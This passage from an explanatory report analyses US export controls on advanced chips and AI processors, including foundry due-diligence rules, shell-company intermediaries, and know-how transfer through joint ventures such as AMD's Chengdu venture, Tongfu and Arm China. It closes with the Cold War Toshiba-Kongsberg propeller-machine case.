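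TSMC could face a penalty even if Sophgo deceived it, because liability is strict. According to a Dutch summary by Tweakers, Reuters reported in April 2025 that the Commerce Department was considering a penalty of $1 billion or more. The House committee's 2026 report still called the penalty "potential".

GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, paid far less for a much simpler mistake. Evertiq reported a $500,000 penalty for 74 unlicensed shipments, worth $17.1 million, to an affiliate of the Chinese foundry SMIC. The affiliate had been on the Entity List since 2020, so GlobalFoundries could have caught the mistake by checking its name against the list. By contrast, Sophgo was not on any list when TSMC took its orders.

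The 50 percent test would not have helped either unless Huawei owned at least half of Sophgo, and the published accounts mention no such stake. The headquarters test covered Sophgo because it is Chinese, but only for chips above the performance limits. The foundry therefore needed a reliable way to tell whether the chips it was making exceeded those limits.

### The presumption in the January 2025 rule

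BIS issued the Foundry Due Diligence Rule in the same month as Sophgo's listing. It covers logic chips, which do the calculations in a computer, if a foundry makes them with a 16- or 14-nanometre process or anything newer. The foundry and the packager must presume that such a chip is a controlled AI chip for data centres, and that they need a licence to export it. They can overcome the presumption in three ways:

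1. The designer is "approved" or "authorised".
2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, and attests that the finished product contains fewer than 30 billion transistors.
3. A packager on BIS's approved list does the packaging and makes the same attestation.

If the product has no HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

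A foundry can calculate a die's transistor count without reading the design file, by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors the process can fit into each square millimetre. Suppose Sarn, an invented design company, orders a 300-square-millimetre die on a process that fits 90 million transistors into each square millimetre. The die counts as 27 billion transistors, which is under the limit. If a packager mounts two of these dies in one case, the product has 54 billion and the presumption stands. The foundry can calculate the figure for one die, but the packager knows how many dies go into the product.

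The transistor count is easy to check but only a rough guide to performance, which also depends on how the designer uses the transistors. The House committee warned that a Chinese designer could stay just under the transistor limit, leave out HBM and still get chips that exceeded the American performance limits. It wanted BIS to abolish the exceptions for chips with few transistors.

Approved designers are companies that BIS and other agencies have vetted. BIS's *Supplement No. 6 to Part 740* (2025) lists 33, including Nvidia, Apple, Boeing and the Taiwanese company MediaTek. The 24 approved packagers include TSMC and Samsung. A company cannot join either list if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country.

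Authorised status began as a stopgap for designers that BIS had not yet vetted. A designer qualified automatically if it was headquartered in Taiwan or one of the mostly allied countries in Country Groups A:1 and A:5, had no ultimate parent in Macau or an embargoed country, and agreed to give its foundry certain information. The foundry passes that information to BIS every quarter, along with the names and quantities of the chips it has sold to the designer.

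The foundry must also complete a vetting form on each authorised designer. The form includes questions about whether the company is genuine, whether it matches a name on a government screening list, whether a freight forwarder appears as the final destination, and whether anyone seems to be overpaying. An unresolved "yes" is a red flag.

Designers were due to lose automatic authorisation in April 2026. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026. After that, only designers that have applied for approval can be authorised, and only for 180 days. A company that applies on the last day would keep its status until 29 June 2027.

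### A year and a half of doubt

Under the presumption, a chip counted as controlled, but the worldwide licence requirement for controlled chips came from the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS's announcement in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule left foundries unsure whether they still needed a licence to send a presumed AI chip to an unapproved designer outside China.

Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* describes an August 2026 letter about this from Representative John Moolenaar, the House committee's chairman. The article says the administration had announced it would not enforce the foundry rule. Moolenaar wrote only that the announcement about the AI Diffusion Rule had "created ambiguity", which is probably more accurate. He also wrote that foundries had generally kept complying. Complying was the safer choice, since a foundry that followed a lapsed rule lost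 some orders, while one that ignored a valid rule risked a penalty like the one TSMC could face.

Moolenaar proposed that BIS either confirm the old requirement in guidance or rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and write the requirement into section 744.23 of the EAR. Three months later, BIS did the latter.

### What changed in November 2026

Under the November 2026 rule's addition to section 744.23, anyone exporting a controlled AI chip for a designer that is neither approved nor authorised needs a licence, whatever the destination (National Law Review, 2026). A foundry in Taiwan therefore needs a licence to send such a designer's dies to a packager in Japan, even though Japan is a close American ally.

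BIS also withdrew the two packaging attestations for many designers. A designer can no longer rely on a transistor count if it is in one of the five countries with the new licence requirement, such as Malaysia, or in a country that BIS treats as sensitive because of national security, missile technology or an arms embargo. The same applies if its ultimate parent is headquartered in any of these countries. These designers must be approved or authorised, and Chinese companies can be neither. BIS explained that the government wanted oversight of companies from certain countries that use advanced factories in third countries.

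Within days, TSMC ordered a halt to affected Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtained a licence, according to *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times that cited two people familiar with the matter. Chinese designers could generally still use 28- and 40-nanometre processes if their chips had no HBM or advanced packaging. TSMC said it would comply with the new regulations and did not comment on market rumours.

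Another source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers were still using TSMC's 7-nanometre process up to 19 November, but Reuters could not verify the arrangements. If the source was right, those designers had either kept their chips under the transistor limits or obtained licences. Keeping chips under the limits would support the House committee's warning.

### Which intermediaries the rules catch

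Suppose Orrin, the invented AI developer from an embargoed country, wants its own processor, and Sarn orders it from a foundry while hiding Orrin's involvement. Whether the foundry needs a licence depends mostly on where Sarn is.

| Sarn, ordering for Orrin | January 2025 rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Is a Chinese company | Licence, unless the foundry or an approved packager attests to a low transistor count | Licence |
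| Is in Singapore or Malaysia, and Orrin secretly owns it | Same as above | Licence, unless BIS has approved Sarn |
| Is in a country whose designers can be authorised, and Orrin secretly owns it | No licence unless someone discovers the owner | No licence unless someone discovers the owner; Sarn must apply for approval by 31 December 2026 |
| Is an approved designer | No licence | No licence |

Sophgo was in the same position as the Chinese company. Under the January rule, TSMC could not have relied on Sophgo's description of the chip, and it would have needed a licence to ship bare dies to a packager that was not on the approved list. The Institute for Progress expected these requirements to stop Huawei from getting TSMC dies through shell companies. An order for a chip with a low transistor count could still have gone through until November 2026.

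The controls have improved most in dealing with intermediaries in Southeast Asia, because the foundry no longer has to find out who owns them. BIS wrote in January 2025 that it had seen persistent attempts to evade the controls through shell companies. In Singapore, a shell company now faces the same licence requirement as a genuine designer.

The rules are weaker where they still depend on customers reporting their ownership truthfully. An authorised designer's ultimate parent must not be in an embargoed country, but a foundry may be unable to correct a false answer. The quarterly reports help somewhat, since BIS can notice a company with no known products ordering large numbers of AI chips. The end of automatic authorisation should help more, because applicants have to document their ownership to a committee of several agencies. Until then, much depends on the foundry's own checks. According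 to Reuters' sources, TSMC's new guidance covers customers' parents, major shareholders, packagers and shipping routes, including for orders placed through subsidiaries and intermediaries in Europe, Japan and the United States.

An approved designer could in theory order chips for someone else, and the presumption would not stop it. But large companies like Nvidia and Apple would risk losing their approved status, and foundries must still check approved designers.

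### What honest designers have to do

The presumption covers far more than AI chips, because foundries have used 16- and 14-nanometre processes for about a decade to make chips for phones, televisions and cars. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, *Nikkei Asia* found that TSMC had paused shipments to both Chinese and non-Chinese designers while it checked their status. One of its sources expected delays for "many emerging startups in many Asian nations". The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) notes that Tom's Hardware did not report how many shipments were held or for how long.

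The *Financial Times* reported that TSMC and Samsung had also told some consumer electronics makers to expect a pause. People News' *美禁令生效！傳停供中國16奈米晶片 台積電回應了*, a Taiwanese report on that story, mentions the phone brands Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo as part of TSMC's supply chain. Foundries could previously clear some phone chips by showing they were not AI chips. In South Korea, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) described worries that Samsung's foundry and Korean packagers would suffer because approved packagers can no longer clear chips quickly for designers in third countries.

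Some honest designers have no quick way to get their chips. Holland & Knight notes that a company headquartered outside Taiwan and Country Groups A:1 and A:5 cannot be authorised, and gives Israel as the most notable example. An Israeli start-up with an AI chip may not receive its chips until it gets approval or its foundry gets a licence. Israel has many chip designers, and BIS has not described Chinese shell companies there, so the exclusion looks more like a side effect of the rule than its aim.

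BIS said in January 2025 that designers in the countries eligible for authorisation accounted for the vast majority of foundries' revenue. Revenue share is a poor measure of how many small companies the rule affects, because a start-up's orders make up very little of TSMC's revenue.

The approval process also favours established companies. The committee considers whether an applicant has complied with export controls and has been buying advanced chips for a long time. A company designing its first chip has no such record. It can still qualify if it has "credible plans" and supplies details of its ownership and record-keeping, and the committee can ask for an inspection.

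The official estimates of this burden are small. When BIS extended the deadline in April 2026, it expected 75 more requests for advisory opinions, which is how designers apply, and 38 hours of extra work, or about half an hour per request. That is plausible for filling in a form, but it excludes the time a start-up spends waiting while its dies are at the foundry and it is still paying its engineers.

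## How does a joint venture pass on know-how?

A joint venture can teach a restricted partner's engineers how to design or package chips, even if the partner receives few chips or none. The engineers keep that knowledge after the venture ends. By contrast, a foundry that makes chips for a restricted customer supplies the chips without sharing its methods.

### What the EAR control

The EAR control know-how under the term "technology", meaning the information someone needs to develop, produce, use or repair an item. It can be released in any form, including a drawing, a telephone call or what a visitor notices on a factory tour. Similar rules apply to source code, the version of a program that people can read and edit. Technical assistance, such as training or consulting, counts when the person giving it passes on controlled information.

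Engineers can share much of what they know about a controlled chip without a licence. Many entries on the Commerce Control List restrict only the technology "required" for a product, which the EAR define as the technology peculiarly responsible for the product reaching the controlled performance or function. If a chip is on the list because of its speed, the circuit design that makes it fast is controlled, but a general method of testing chips for faults probably is not. Published information, including the text of patents, is outside the EAR.

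A company can export controlled technology by sharing it with a foreign national, even within one office. Suppose a chip designer in California employs a Chinese citizen who is not a permanent resident of the United States. If that engineer opens a controlled design file at work, the company has made a deemed export to China and needs the same licence as if it had sent the file to Shanghai. The same rule applies abroad. If Pellam's American supplier has taught Pellam controlled technology, and Pellam's staff explain that technology to an engineer from Orrin in their joint office, Pellam has reexported it to Orrin's country.

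A separate 2022 rule requires Americans to get a licence to support advanced chip production in China, whatever information they use. It applies to American companies and to citizens and permanent residents wherever they live. In 2023 BIS exempted most individuals who work for companies headquartered in the United States or close allies. BIS wrote the rule with factories in mind, so it is much less clear that it covers an American who joins a Chinese company that only designs processors.

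Enforcing any of this is harder than enforcing a limit on chips. Nvidia could send staff to Malaysia to count Megaspeed's servers, and Bloomberg could trace a rack by its serial number, but nobody can do that with know-how. The person who passes it on still has it, copying it is free, and no inspector can establish where it is. A licence can forbid an engineer to use what she has learned, but she will still know it. Know-how loses value as designs become obsolete, and it may be useless without the right factory or software, but a government that changes its mind cannot recover it.

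Know-how also moves when people change jobs. The Fab's *Technology Transfer*, a chapter of an unsigned online book on the chip industry, describes how Liang Mong-song, a former TSMC researcher, became co-chief executive of the Chinese foundry SMIC in 2017. By industry estimates, he brought several dozen former TSMC engineers with him. SMIC was producing samples of 14-nanometre chips by 2019. Some employers have hidden their identity when hiring. In March 2021 Taiwanese prosecutors raided two chip-design firms, WiseCore Technology and IC Link. According to the same chapter, both firms looked independent, but the Beijing company Bitmain had set them up to hire Taiwanese engineers who could stay in Taiwan.

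### AMD's two companies in Chengdu

The best-documented transfer of processor know-how to China began when AMD, an American chipmaker, needed money. AMD makes x86 processors, the type in most servers and personal computers. *How a Big U.S. Chip Maker Gave China the 'Keys to the Kingdom'* (O'Keeffe and Spegele, 2019), a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that some analysts expected AMD to seek bankruptcy protection when Lisa Su became its chief executive in October 2014. Three weeks later, she met a vice minister in Beijing who urged her to work with Chinese partners.

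In February 2016, AMD formed a joint venture with Tianjin Haiguang Advanced Technology Investment (THATIC), which now trades as Hygon. Hygon's main shareholder was Sugon, a supercomputer maker with military customers. The venture consisted of two companies in Chengdu with nearly identical names, and AMD had a different position in each.

| | Chengdu Haiguang Microelectronics | Chengdu Haiguang Integrated Circuit |
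|---|---|---|
| AMD's stake | Majority | Minority |
| Hygon's stake | Minority | Majority |
| Work | Held the licence to AMD's x86 technology and managed production | Designed server products around it and sold them |

AMD's *10-K* for 2018, its annual report to American investors, describes the stakes only as "majority" and "minority", while The Fab puts AMD's share of the microelectronics company at 51 percent. Accounts also differ slightly on what the sales company did. O'Keeffe and Spegele wrote that it designed the devices that used the chips, while BIS described it as a designer of x86 chips.

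AMD received its shares in exchange for patents, and Hygon paid for everything else AMD provided. Because patents are public, they mainly gave the venture permission to use AMD's inventions, not new knowledge. The know-how came through a separate licence for a processor design. AMD was to receive about $293 million for this licence over several years as the work reached agreed milestones, plus royalties on sales. AMD also gave the venture engineering and technical support. In March 2017 the two sides signed a second agreement, which covered further development work and intellectual property and also included royalties.

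AMD recorded $88 million from the first licence in 2016 and $52 million in 2017. The $86 million it recorded in 2018 came from the second agreement, so the $226 million total that some reports give for those years combines income from both. Tom's Hardware's *AMD Fires Back at China Chip Accusations in Strongly Worded Statement* lists another $60 million for the first three months of 2019. If that came from the first licence, AMD had recorded $200 million of the $293 million by then.

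By AMD's account, its obligation under the first licence to stay involved in product development ended in mid-2017, and all the technology milestones in the second agreement had been met by the third quarter of 2018. AMD had therefore passed on most of its know-how months before the American government acted against the venture.

It is less clear who made the decisions. O'Keeffe and Spegele described the microelectronics company as under AMD's control, which let AMD share its technology while keeping charge of the company that used it. But AMD told investors that it did not have "unilateral power" to direct the development, manufacture or sale of the venture's products, so it left both companies out of its consolidated accounts. Both descriptions can be true, because a company can own most of the shares in a licence holder and still need its partner's agreement on what to build. Anyone who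 looked only at AMD's majority stake would have overestimated its power.

Hygon (2022) told the Shanghai stock exchange, in reply to its questions, that Wang Zhengfu, formerly Sugon's operations officer, chaired the board of the sales company and took part in major decisions at the microelectronics company, where AMD had the majority.

### Why the venture needed no licence

O'Keeffe and Spegele reported that AMD did not apply for an export licence because it had removed the parts of the processor that would have required one, such as its encryption technology. That fits the EAR's definition of "required" technology, because once the controlled function was gone, information about the rest of the chip no longer needed a licence because of that function. China had its own encryption standards and did not need AMD's. The Fab describes the resulting chip, Dhyana, as almost the same as AMD's EPYC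 server processor, with Chinese encryption in place of American.

The deal also avoided review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments that can recommend that the president block a foreign purchase of an American business. Pentagon officials repeatedly asked AMD to submit the deal. AMD answered that the committee had no authority over such a venture, and the Treasury, which chairs it, agreed. Hygon had gained a share of two new companies in China rather than any part of AMD.

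Some current and former officials told the Journal that AMD had created two linked companies to get around the rules. AMD replied that it had chosen the structure for business and technological reasons, and to comply with the rules. The second company also served another purpose. Because a Chinese company controlled it, the partners could present its products as Chinese, and Beijing wanted domestic processors. Neither side needed to hide this purpose from American regulators.

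In its June 2019 statement, which Tom's Hardware printed in full, AMD said it had briefed the Defense and Commerce departments and other agencies from 2015 onwards and received "no objections whatsoever". It added that Commerce had told it, before any transfer, that the technology was not restricted. O'Keeffe and Spegele reported that Commerce sent AMD a letter in June 2017 saying it suspected the deal of violating export controls. Both accounts may be true, because AMD's statement concerns the period before the venture began, and the letter came sixteen months later, three months after the second agreement. Nothing public shows whether that agreement prompted the letter. Fortune (2019) reported that AMD accused the Journal of errors and omissions, while the newspaper stood by its story.

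AMD may have been open with the government about who owned the venture, but the partners described its purpose differently to different audiences. American managers told employees that Dhyana was for commercial customers such as Baidu and Tencent. Sugon told Chinese state media that x86 technology could help China build the first exascale supercomputer, a machine that performs a billion billion calculations a second. Pentagon officials became alarmed after they learned of a presentation in China where the partners promoted the deal as a way for the country to become a leader in processors. At the time, AMD was telling Washington that the technology was not state of the art.

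### The Entity List action of June 2019

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Sugon, Hygon and both Chengdu companies on the Entity List on 24 June 2019, along with the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which belongs to a research institute of the Chinese military. According to the bureau's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), Sugon had publicly acknowledged military uses and users of its computers. BIS listed Hygon and the joint venture because of Sugon's ownership of Hygon and Hygon's ownership of the Chengdu companies, which in its view created a significant risk. It did not accuse Hygon or the joint venture of any act of their own.

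After the listing, suppliers needed a licence for anything subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial. The law firm Baker McKenzie pointed out that this covered technology and software as well as goods, and applied to suppliers outside the United States. AMD said it had stopped transferring technology to the listed companies. But Lisa Su had already told Tom's Hardware that AMD was not licensing any newer designs to the venture, so even without the listing Hygon would have been limited to Zen, the design behind the first EPYC processors.

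BIS called Sugon the "majority owner" of Hygon. When Hygon went public three years later, the broker's note *国产 CPU 领军，受益于行业信创加速，成长空间广阔* (缪 and 张, 2022) gave Sugon's stake as 32.10 percent. The stake may have shrunk in between, or BIS may have counted shares that Sugon did not formally own.

Two of Hygon's other large shareholders had close ties to Sugon. One was an investment partnership that held 12.41 percent of Hygon and that two former senior vice presidents of Sugon had controlled in turn. The other held 6.99 percent on behalf of Hygon's employees, and all four members of its management committee had worked for Sugon, three of them as senior engineers. Together with Sugon's own shares, these stakes come to 51.5 percent.

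The Shanghai exchange asked Hygon whether Sugon had sent these people. Hygon answered that they had resigned voluntarily, that there was no special arrangement, and that the partnerships did not act together with Sugon. Nothing in the public record contradicts that. Under the 50 percent test, an exporter would have counted only Sugon's 32.10 percent, because the partnerships were not on any list. BIS restricted Hygon anyway by listing it by name. Whatever the shareholders had agreed, the engineers had brought what they learned at Sugon to Hygon, which was learning from AMD.

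### What Hygon has made since

Hygon told investors in its listing notice (海光信息, 2022) that AMD had stopped providing technical services after the Entity List action and that Hygon had developed its later products itself. It also said that it had kept to the licence agreement and that nobody had prevented it from using the licensed technology.

By the end of 2021 Hygon was selling two generations of server processor and a co-processor for the heavy parallel calculation that AI needs. That year it had revenue of 2.31 billion yuan and made its first annual profit, 327 million yuan, after losing money in 2019 and 2020. The summary of its 2025 annual report, *2025年年度报告摘要* (2026), gives dividends of 557 million yuan as 21.88 percent of net profit. This implies a profit of about 2.54 billion yuan, nearly eight times the 2021 figure.

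In June 2025, when Hygon's board proposed taking over Sugon by issuing new shares, it wrote that Hygon had independently developed several generations of processor. At the end of that year Hygon still had the same 2.32 billion shares as after its 2022 flotation, so the takeover had not happened by then.

Hygon sells to the Chinese state and so has good reason to call its products independent, which makes its claims weak evidence of how far it has moved beyond Zen. Its growth also owes much to demand, which American restrictions increased by making foreign processors harder to buy. But Hygon has kept developing and selling products for years without AMD's help. In 2019 AMD said it had protected its technology from being reverse engineered to develop future generations. Either those protections did not prevent Hygon from building on Zen, or Hygon's licence allowed it to.

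AMD also kept its interest in the venture after the listing. The annual report it filed in 2021 still mentioned its shares in both companies and the royalties it expected from them. The Entity List restricts what suppliers may send to a company, but they may still receive money from it.

### Tongfu's permanent licence

In April 2016, AMD also sold 85 percent stakes in its packaging plants in Suzhou, China, and Penang, Malaysia, to the Chinese packager Tongfu Microelectronics, and kept the other 15 percent. AMD reported net proceeds of about $342 million. Press accounts give a price of $371 million, which is presumably the figure before costs and adjustments.

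The two plants came with a licence to use AMD's packaging technology. Wilcox (2026), in *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach*, compared AMD's American filing with one that Tongfu made to China's securities regulator. AMD disclosed that the licence was non-exclusive, perpetual and irrevocable but did not publish the agreement. Tongfu's filing adds that the plants may use the technology free of charge, for AMD "and other customers", and may continue to do so after the other agreements end, even if AMD sells its remaining shares. The licence covers only the two plants, and Tongfu cannot transfer it. A Chinese state investment fund supplied about three-quarters of the purchase money.

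Packaging seemed routine in 2016 but has since become one of the main limits on the supply of AI chips. BIS began approving packagers only in 2025, nine years after the sale. No Chinese packager is on its approved list, and the Penang plant cannot be added because its ultimate parent is in China.

American rules cannot reach what Tongfu's engineers already know, but they can still restrict the company, contrary to Wilcox's conclusion that it is beyond their reach. A foundry needs a licence to send advanced AI dies to an unapproved packager, regardless of what that packager learned from AMD. The word "irrevocable" binds AMD, not the American government, so BIS could also add Tongfu to the Entity List and cut it off from American machines, spare parts and software. BIS cannot take back methods that the staff in Suzhou have used for a decade, or easily find out who they are using them for.

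Listing Tongfu would also hurt AMD, which sold control of the two plants but still depends on them. AMD's purchases from the plants grew from $265 million in 2016 to $1.5 billion in the first nine months of 2025, and Wilcox found no other supplier that could replace them for AMD's main processors.

There is little evidence that Tongfu used AMD's methods for a restricted company. In its 2016 filing, Tongfu named HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design subsidiary, as an important customer, in a passage about the former AMD plants. Wilcox found no later filing that documents use of the licensed technology for anyone but AMD. On investor websites, Tongfu has declined to say whether the Penang plant packages Huawei's Ascend AI processors. The licence permits such work, but that does not show it took place.

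### A dismissed chief executive who stayed

Arm, the British company whose processor designs are in nearly every smartphone, found that its shares in a Chinese joint venture gave it little power in a dispute. In 2018 it sold 51 percent of its Chinese subsidiary to a group of mostly Chinese investors for about $775 million. The new company, Arm China, had no hidden owners. It licensed Arm's designs to Chinese customers and developed some of its own.

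In June 2020 Arm and Hopu, the investment firm that led the Chinese shareholders, announced that Arm China's board had voted to remove its chief executive, Allen Wu, because of undisclosed conflicts of interest. Wu rejected the decision and stayed in office. He was the company's registered legal representative, which under Chinese law allowed him to sign for it, and he had the official seal that its documents carry. The main shareholders on both sides wanted him gone but could not remove him until April 2022, when the authorities in Shenzhen registered a new legal representative.

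An exporter who correctly applied the 50 percent test to Arm China during those years would not have learned who was running the company. The case also weakens the idea that a Western partner can protect its know-how by keeping a majority, as AMD did in Chengdu. If shareholders with nearly all the votes could not replace a chief executive, 51 percent would not have guaranteed AMD much control in a serious dispute.

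Arm still had one advantage that did not depend on shares or seals: it developed the next generation of designs and could decide what to supply. AMD was in the same position when it declined to license Zen's successor. That advantage lasts only as long as the partner needs the next generation, and Hygon's 2022 account suggests that Hygon had learned to continue without AMD's. By Arm's 2023 public offering, its indirect stake in Arm China had fallen below 5 percent. Arm warned investors that neither it nor its owner, SoftBank, controlled Arm China, which accounted for about a quarter of Arm's revenue.

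### How much did China gain?

Not all of the ventures succeeded. In January 2016 the American chip company Qualcomm and the government of Guizhou province founded Huaxintong Semiconductor to make server processors from Qualcomm's Arm-based design. The Fab puts their combined investment at $570 million. The company's first chip reached limited production in late 2018, but the owners began to close the business in April 2019. Qualcomm had already left the server market, so no one was left to develop the design, and Guizhou stopped paying. Some of Huaxintong's engineers presumably took useful experience to other firms, but there is no public account of where they went.

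Like Hygon, Guizhou had a licence, money and local demand. But Hygon also had Sugon, which could put the processors into its own computers, and a core of engineers who had already built such machines. Chinese planners seem to have understood that a licence was only a first step. Sun Ninghui, head of the Chinese Academy of Sciences institute that controls Sugon, compared the strategy to China's approach to high-speed trains, which was to import foreign technology, absorb it and then improve on it.

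AMD has a strong legal defence. No public record shows that the government charged or fined AMD over the venture, and when BIS acted in 2019, it gave Sugon's military business as the reason and did not criticise AMD. AMD's other argument, that the technology was limited, is weaker. AMD told the press that the venture did not use its high-performance chips, yet Dhyana was very close to EPYC, AMD's own server processor. The Zen design was also new when AMD licensed it, since AMD did not sell a Zen processor until 2017, a year after signing the licence. The design was out of date only by mid-2019, when AMD was about to release its successor.

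A better point in AMD's favour is that it seems to have withheld the register-transfer-level code, the editable description from which engineers generate a chip's circuits. The Fab reports, without giving a source, that Lisa Su said the Chinese partners never received it. If so, Hygon's engineers could make minor changes to the design but would have had to work hard to understand it fully.

China could also have obtained some of this elsewhere. Zhaoxin, a venture between the Taiwanese company VIA Technologies and the Shanghai government, had been making x86 processors since before AMD's deal. In June 2016 Sunway TaihuLight, a Chinese supercomputer with Chinese-designed processors, became the fastest in the world. This weakens the claim that China needed AMD's chips to build powerful supercomputers, the use that worried the Pentagon most. But Zhaoxin's processors were slow, and Sunway's could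 not run ordinary x86 software. AMD's design was fast and could run that software. Retired general Robert Spalding, who worked on the issue at the National Security Council, called it "the keys to the kingdom" because so much software depends on x86.

The gain is therefore largest in ordinary servers for Chinese banks, ministries and companies, where a buyer can replace an Intel or AMD machine without rewriting its programs. AMD probably saved Hygon years of work there, but estimating how many would depend on guessing how quickly Zhaoxin or another Chinese firm would have caught up.

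The export rules for AI chips would not prevent AMD from forming the same venture now, because a server processor like the first EPYC has far too little computing power to count as an advanced computing item. Sugon and Hygon are on the Entity List, but an unlisted partner might still receive the design without a licence. Congress also did not give CFIUS clear authority over such ventures. A 2017 bill would have let the committee review more joint ventures abroad, but after heavy opposition from business, the law passed in 2018 left that provision out.

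The main change came from the Treasury, whose rules on outbound investment took effect in January 2025. An American company that joins a Chinese partner in a venture to design processors must now at least notify the Treasury within 30 days of completing the deal, and the rules prohibit ventures for the most advanced chips. The rules apply only to investments, so they would not cover a deal in which AMD sold Hygon a licence for cash and took no shares, even though Hygon would receive the same design.

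## How were such partnerships handled before AI?

American officials disagreed over whether any law covered AMD's two companies in Chengdu. Governments had already faced similar problems with older technology. In the 1980s a Japanese and a Norwegian company equipped a Soviet shipyard with machines for cutting propellers and lied to their own governments about it. In 1994 the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas sold machine tools for a civil aircraft project in China, and some of the tools went to a missile plant. Two American satellite makers, Hughes and Loral, helped Chinese engineers understand why their rockets had failed. Police, courts and auditors had years to work on these cases, so the record is fuller than for Megaspeed.

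### COCOM

During the Cold War, Western countries decided together what to keep from the Soviet Union and its allies through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), which began work in Paris in January 1950. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, lists fifteen members in 1984: the United States, Canada, Japan, Turkey and eleven countries in Western Europe. The members kept three lists of restricted goods, covering atomic energy, munitions and dual-use items. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc had to ask the others for an exception, and a single objection could stop the sale.

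COCOM was not based on a treaty. Each government wrote the lists into its own law and enforced them with its own customs officers and police. COCOM had about a dozen permanent staff and could not punish a government that didn't do this.

COCOM members sometimes sold controlled goods without asking the committee. In 1976 an American company, Cyril Bath, applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government refused at first, then changed its mind because France was already selling the Soviets similar presses. COCOM still blocked the American sale because France had never admitted to selling the presses.

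Goods also reached the Soviet bloc through countries outside the system. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, describes trading firms that declared Yugoslavia as the destination for components, then sent them on to East Germany, Poland or the Soviet Union. Austria alone had an estimated hundred such firms. It tightened its controls after American pressure.

### Propeller machines for a Leningrad shipyard

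Soviet buyers approached Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics group Toshiba, in the mid-1970s. The company refused to sell them advanced milling machines, then saw a French rival, Ratier-Forest, apparently take the order. When the Soviets returned in 1979 and 1980, the company's president told his export manager to "do what had to be done to get the business". TIME's *Beware of Machines in Disguise* takes these details from an inquiry by an American law firm that Toshiba itself hired.

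The Soviet trade organisation Tekmashimport approached Toshiba Machine through Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow. *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm*, a Norwegian study of the affair (Wicken, 1988), reports that the large trading house C. Itoh took over the deal because Wako Koeki was already under scrutiny from export officials, partly for trading with Vietnam. C. Itoh was Toshiba Machine's usual export agent, so its name on the papers looked routine.

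The Soviets insisted that the electronic controllers, which steer the cutting tool, come from Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker. In 1981 the parties signed five contracts. One covered the machines and another their controllers. Under a third, Kongsberg supplied the controllers to Toshiba Machine, which fitted them in Japan. Under the last two, Wako Koeki received a finder's fee.

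Everyone in the chain knew who the customer was, but they hid what was being sold from the licensing authorities. COCOM allowed members to sell milling machines to the Soviet bloc if the machines controlled only two axes (independent directions of movement) at once. A machine that controls more axes can cut a curved propeller blade far more accurately.

| Equipment | What the sellers declared | What they delivered |
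|---|---|---|
| Four Toshiba MBP-110 machines, $17.4 million | A different model, the TDP 70/110, with two axes, for a civilian power project in Leningrad | Nine-axis machines two storeys high |
| Kongsberg controllers and software, about $2 million | A version that controls two axes | A version that controls nine |
| Four Toshiba MF-series machines, $10.7 million | Drilling machines | Five-axis milling machines |

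The machine prices come from King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), and the controller price comes from Wicken. All the equipment went to the Baltic shipyard in Leningrad. When Soviet engineers visited the factory in Japan, staff showed them the simple functions during working hours and the real ones after the other workers had gone home. Toshiba Machine also split the income from one shipment between two half-year accounts so the jump in sales would not stand out.

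Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) approved the licence based on the description on the form. Neither Japanese nor Norwegian customs had the staff to check a machine against its papers, as Wicken points out, so the system depended on companies policing themselves.

### How the sale came out

Wako Koeki dismissed its Moscow representative, Kumagai, who is said to have threatened to expose the sale unless Toshiba paid him. In December 1985 he wrote to COCOM. Pentagon officials said instead that a series of clues led them to the sale without any letter. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a CIA officer's retrospective, dates the first intelligence to early to mid-1986, which would fit a search that began with the letter but doesn't prove it.

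Finding out was easier than getting Japan to act. The United States raised the matter with Japan in 1986, and Japan denied it. An American under secretary of defense tried again in December with better evidence, but Japan rejected that too, relying on information from Toshiba. Toshiba Machine's executives had all told MITI the same false story, while employees burned documents in the factory furnaces. In January 1987 the United States presented its evidence at a COCOM meeting in Paris. Norway began a serious investigation, but Japan issued another denial and changed course only after American newspapers reported the story that spring. Police raided Toshiba Machine's offices on 30 April.

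By then, prosecutors had run out of time to bring most of their case. Japan's three-year limit on bringing charges had expired for the machines, so they could charge people only for parts and software sent later. In March 1988 a Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, about $15,700, and gave two executives suspended sentences of ten months and a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. Norway's limit was two years and ran out on 4 June 1987, during the police investigation. Of the eight people under investigation, prosecutors had charged one, a sales manager accused of giving the licensing authority false information.

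Administrative measures hurt the companies much more than the courts did. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year. King's College London values that ban at over $100 million, more than six thousand times the fine. C. Itoh lost the right to sell machine tools to the bloc for three months, and Norway closed Kongsberg's trading subsidiary. The chairman and the president of Toshiba, Toshiba Machine's parent company, resigned.

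Both countries rewrote their laws within months. Japan raised the maximum sentence from three years to five, which also lengthened the period for bringing charges, and gave MITI more inspectors. Norway proposed a ten-year maximum and controls on services, technology and goods in transit. Norwegian police meanwhile found that Kongsberg had illegally exported more than a hundred control systems to the Soviet Union from 1974 onwards, though most were much less advanced than those in the propeller deal.

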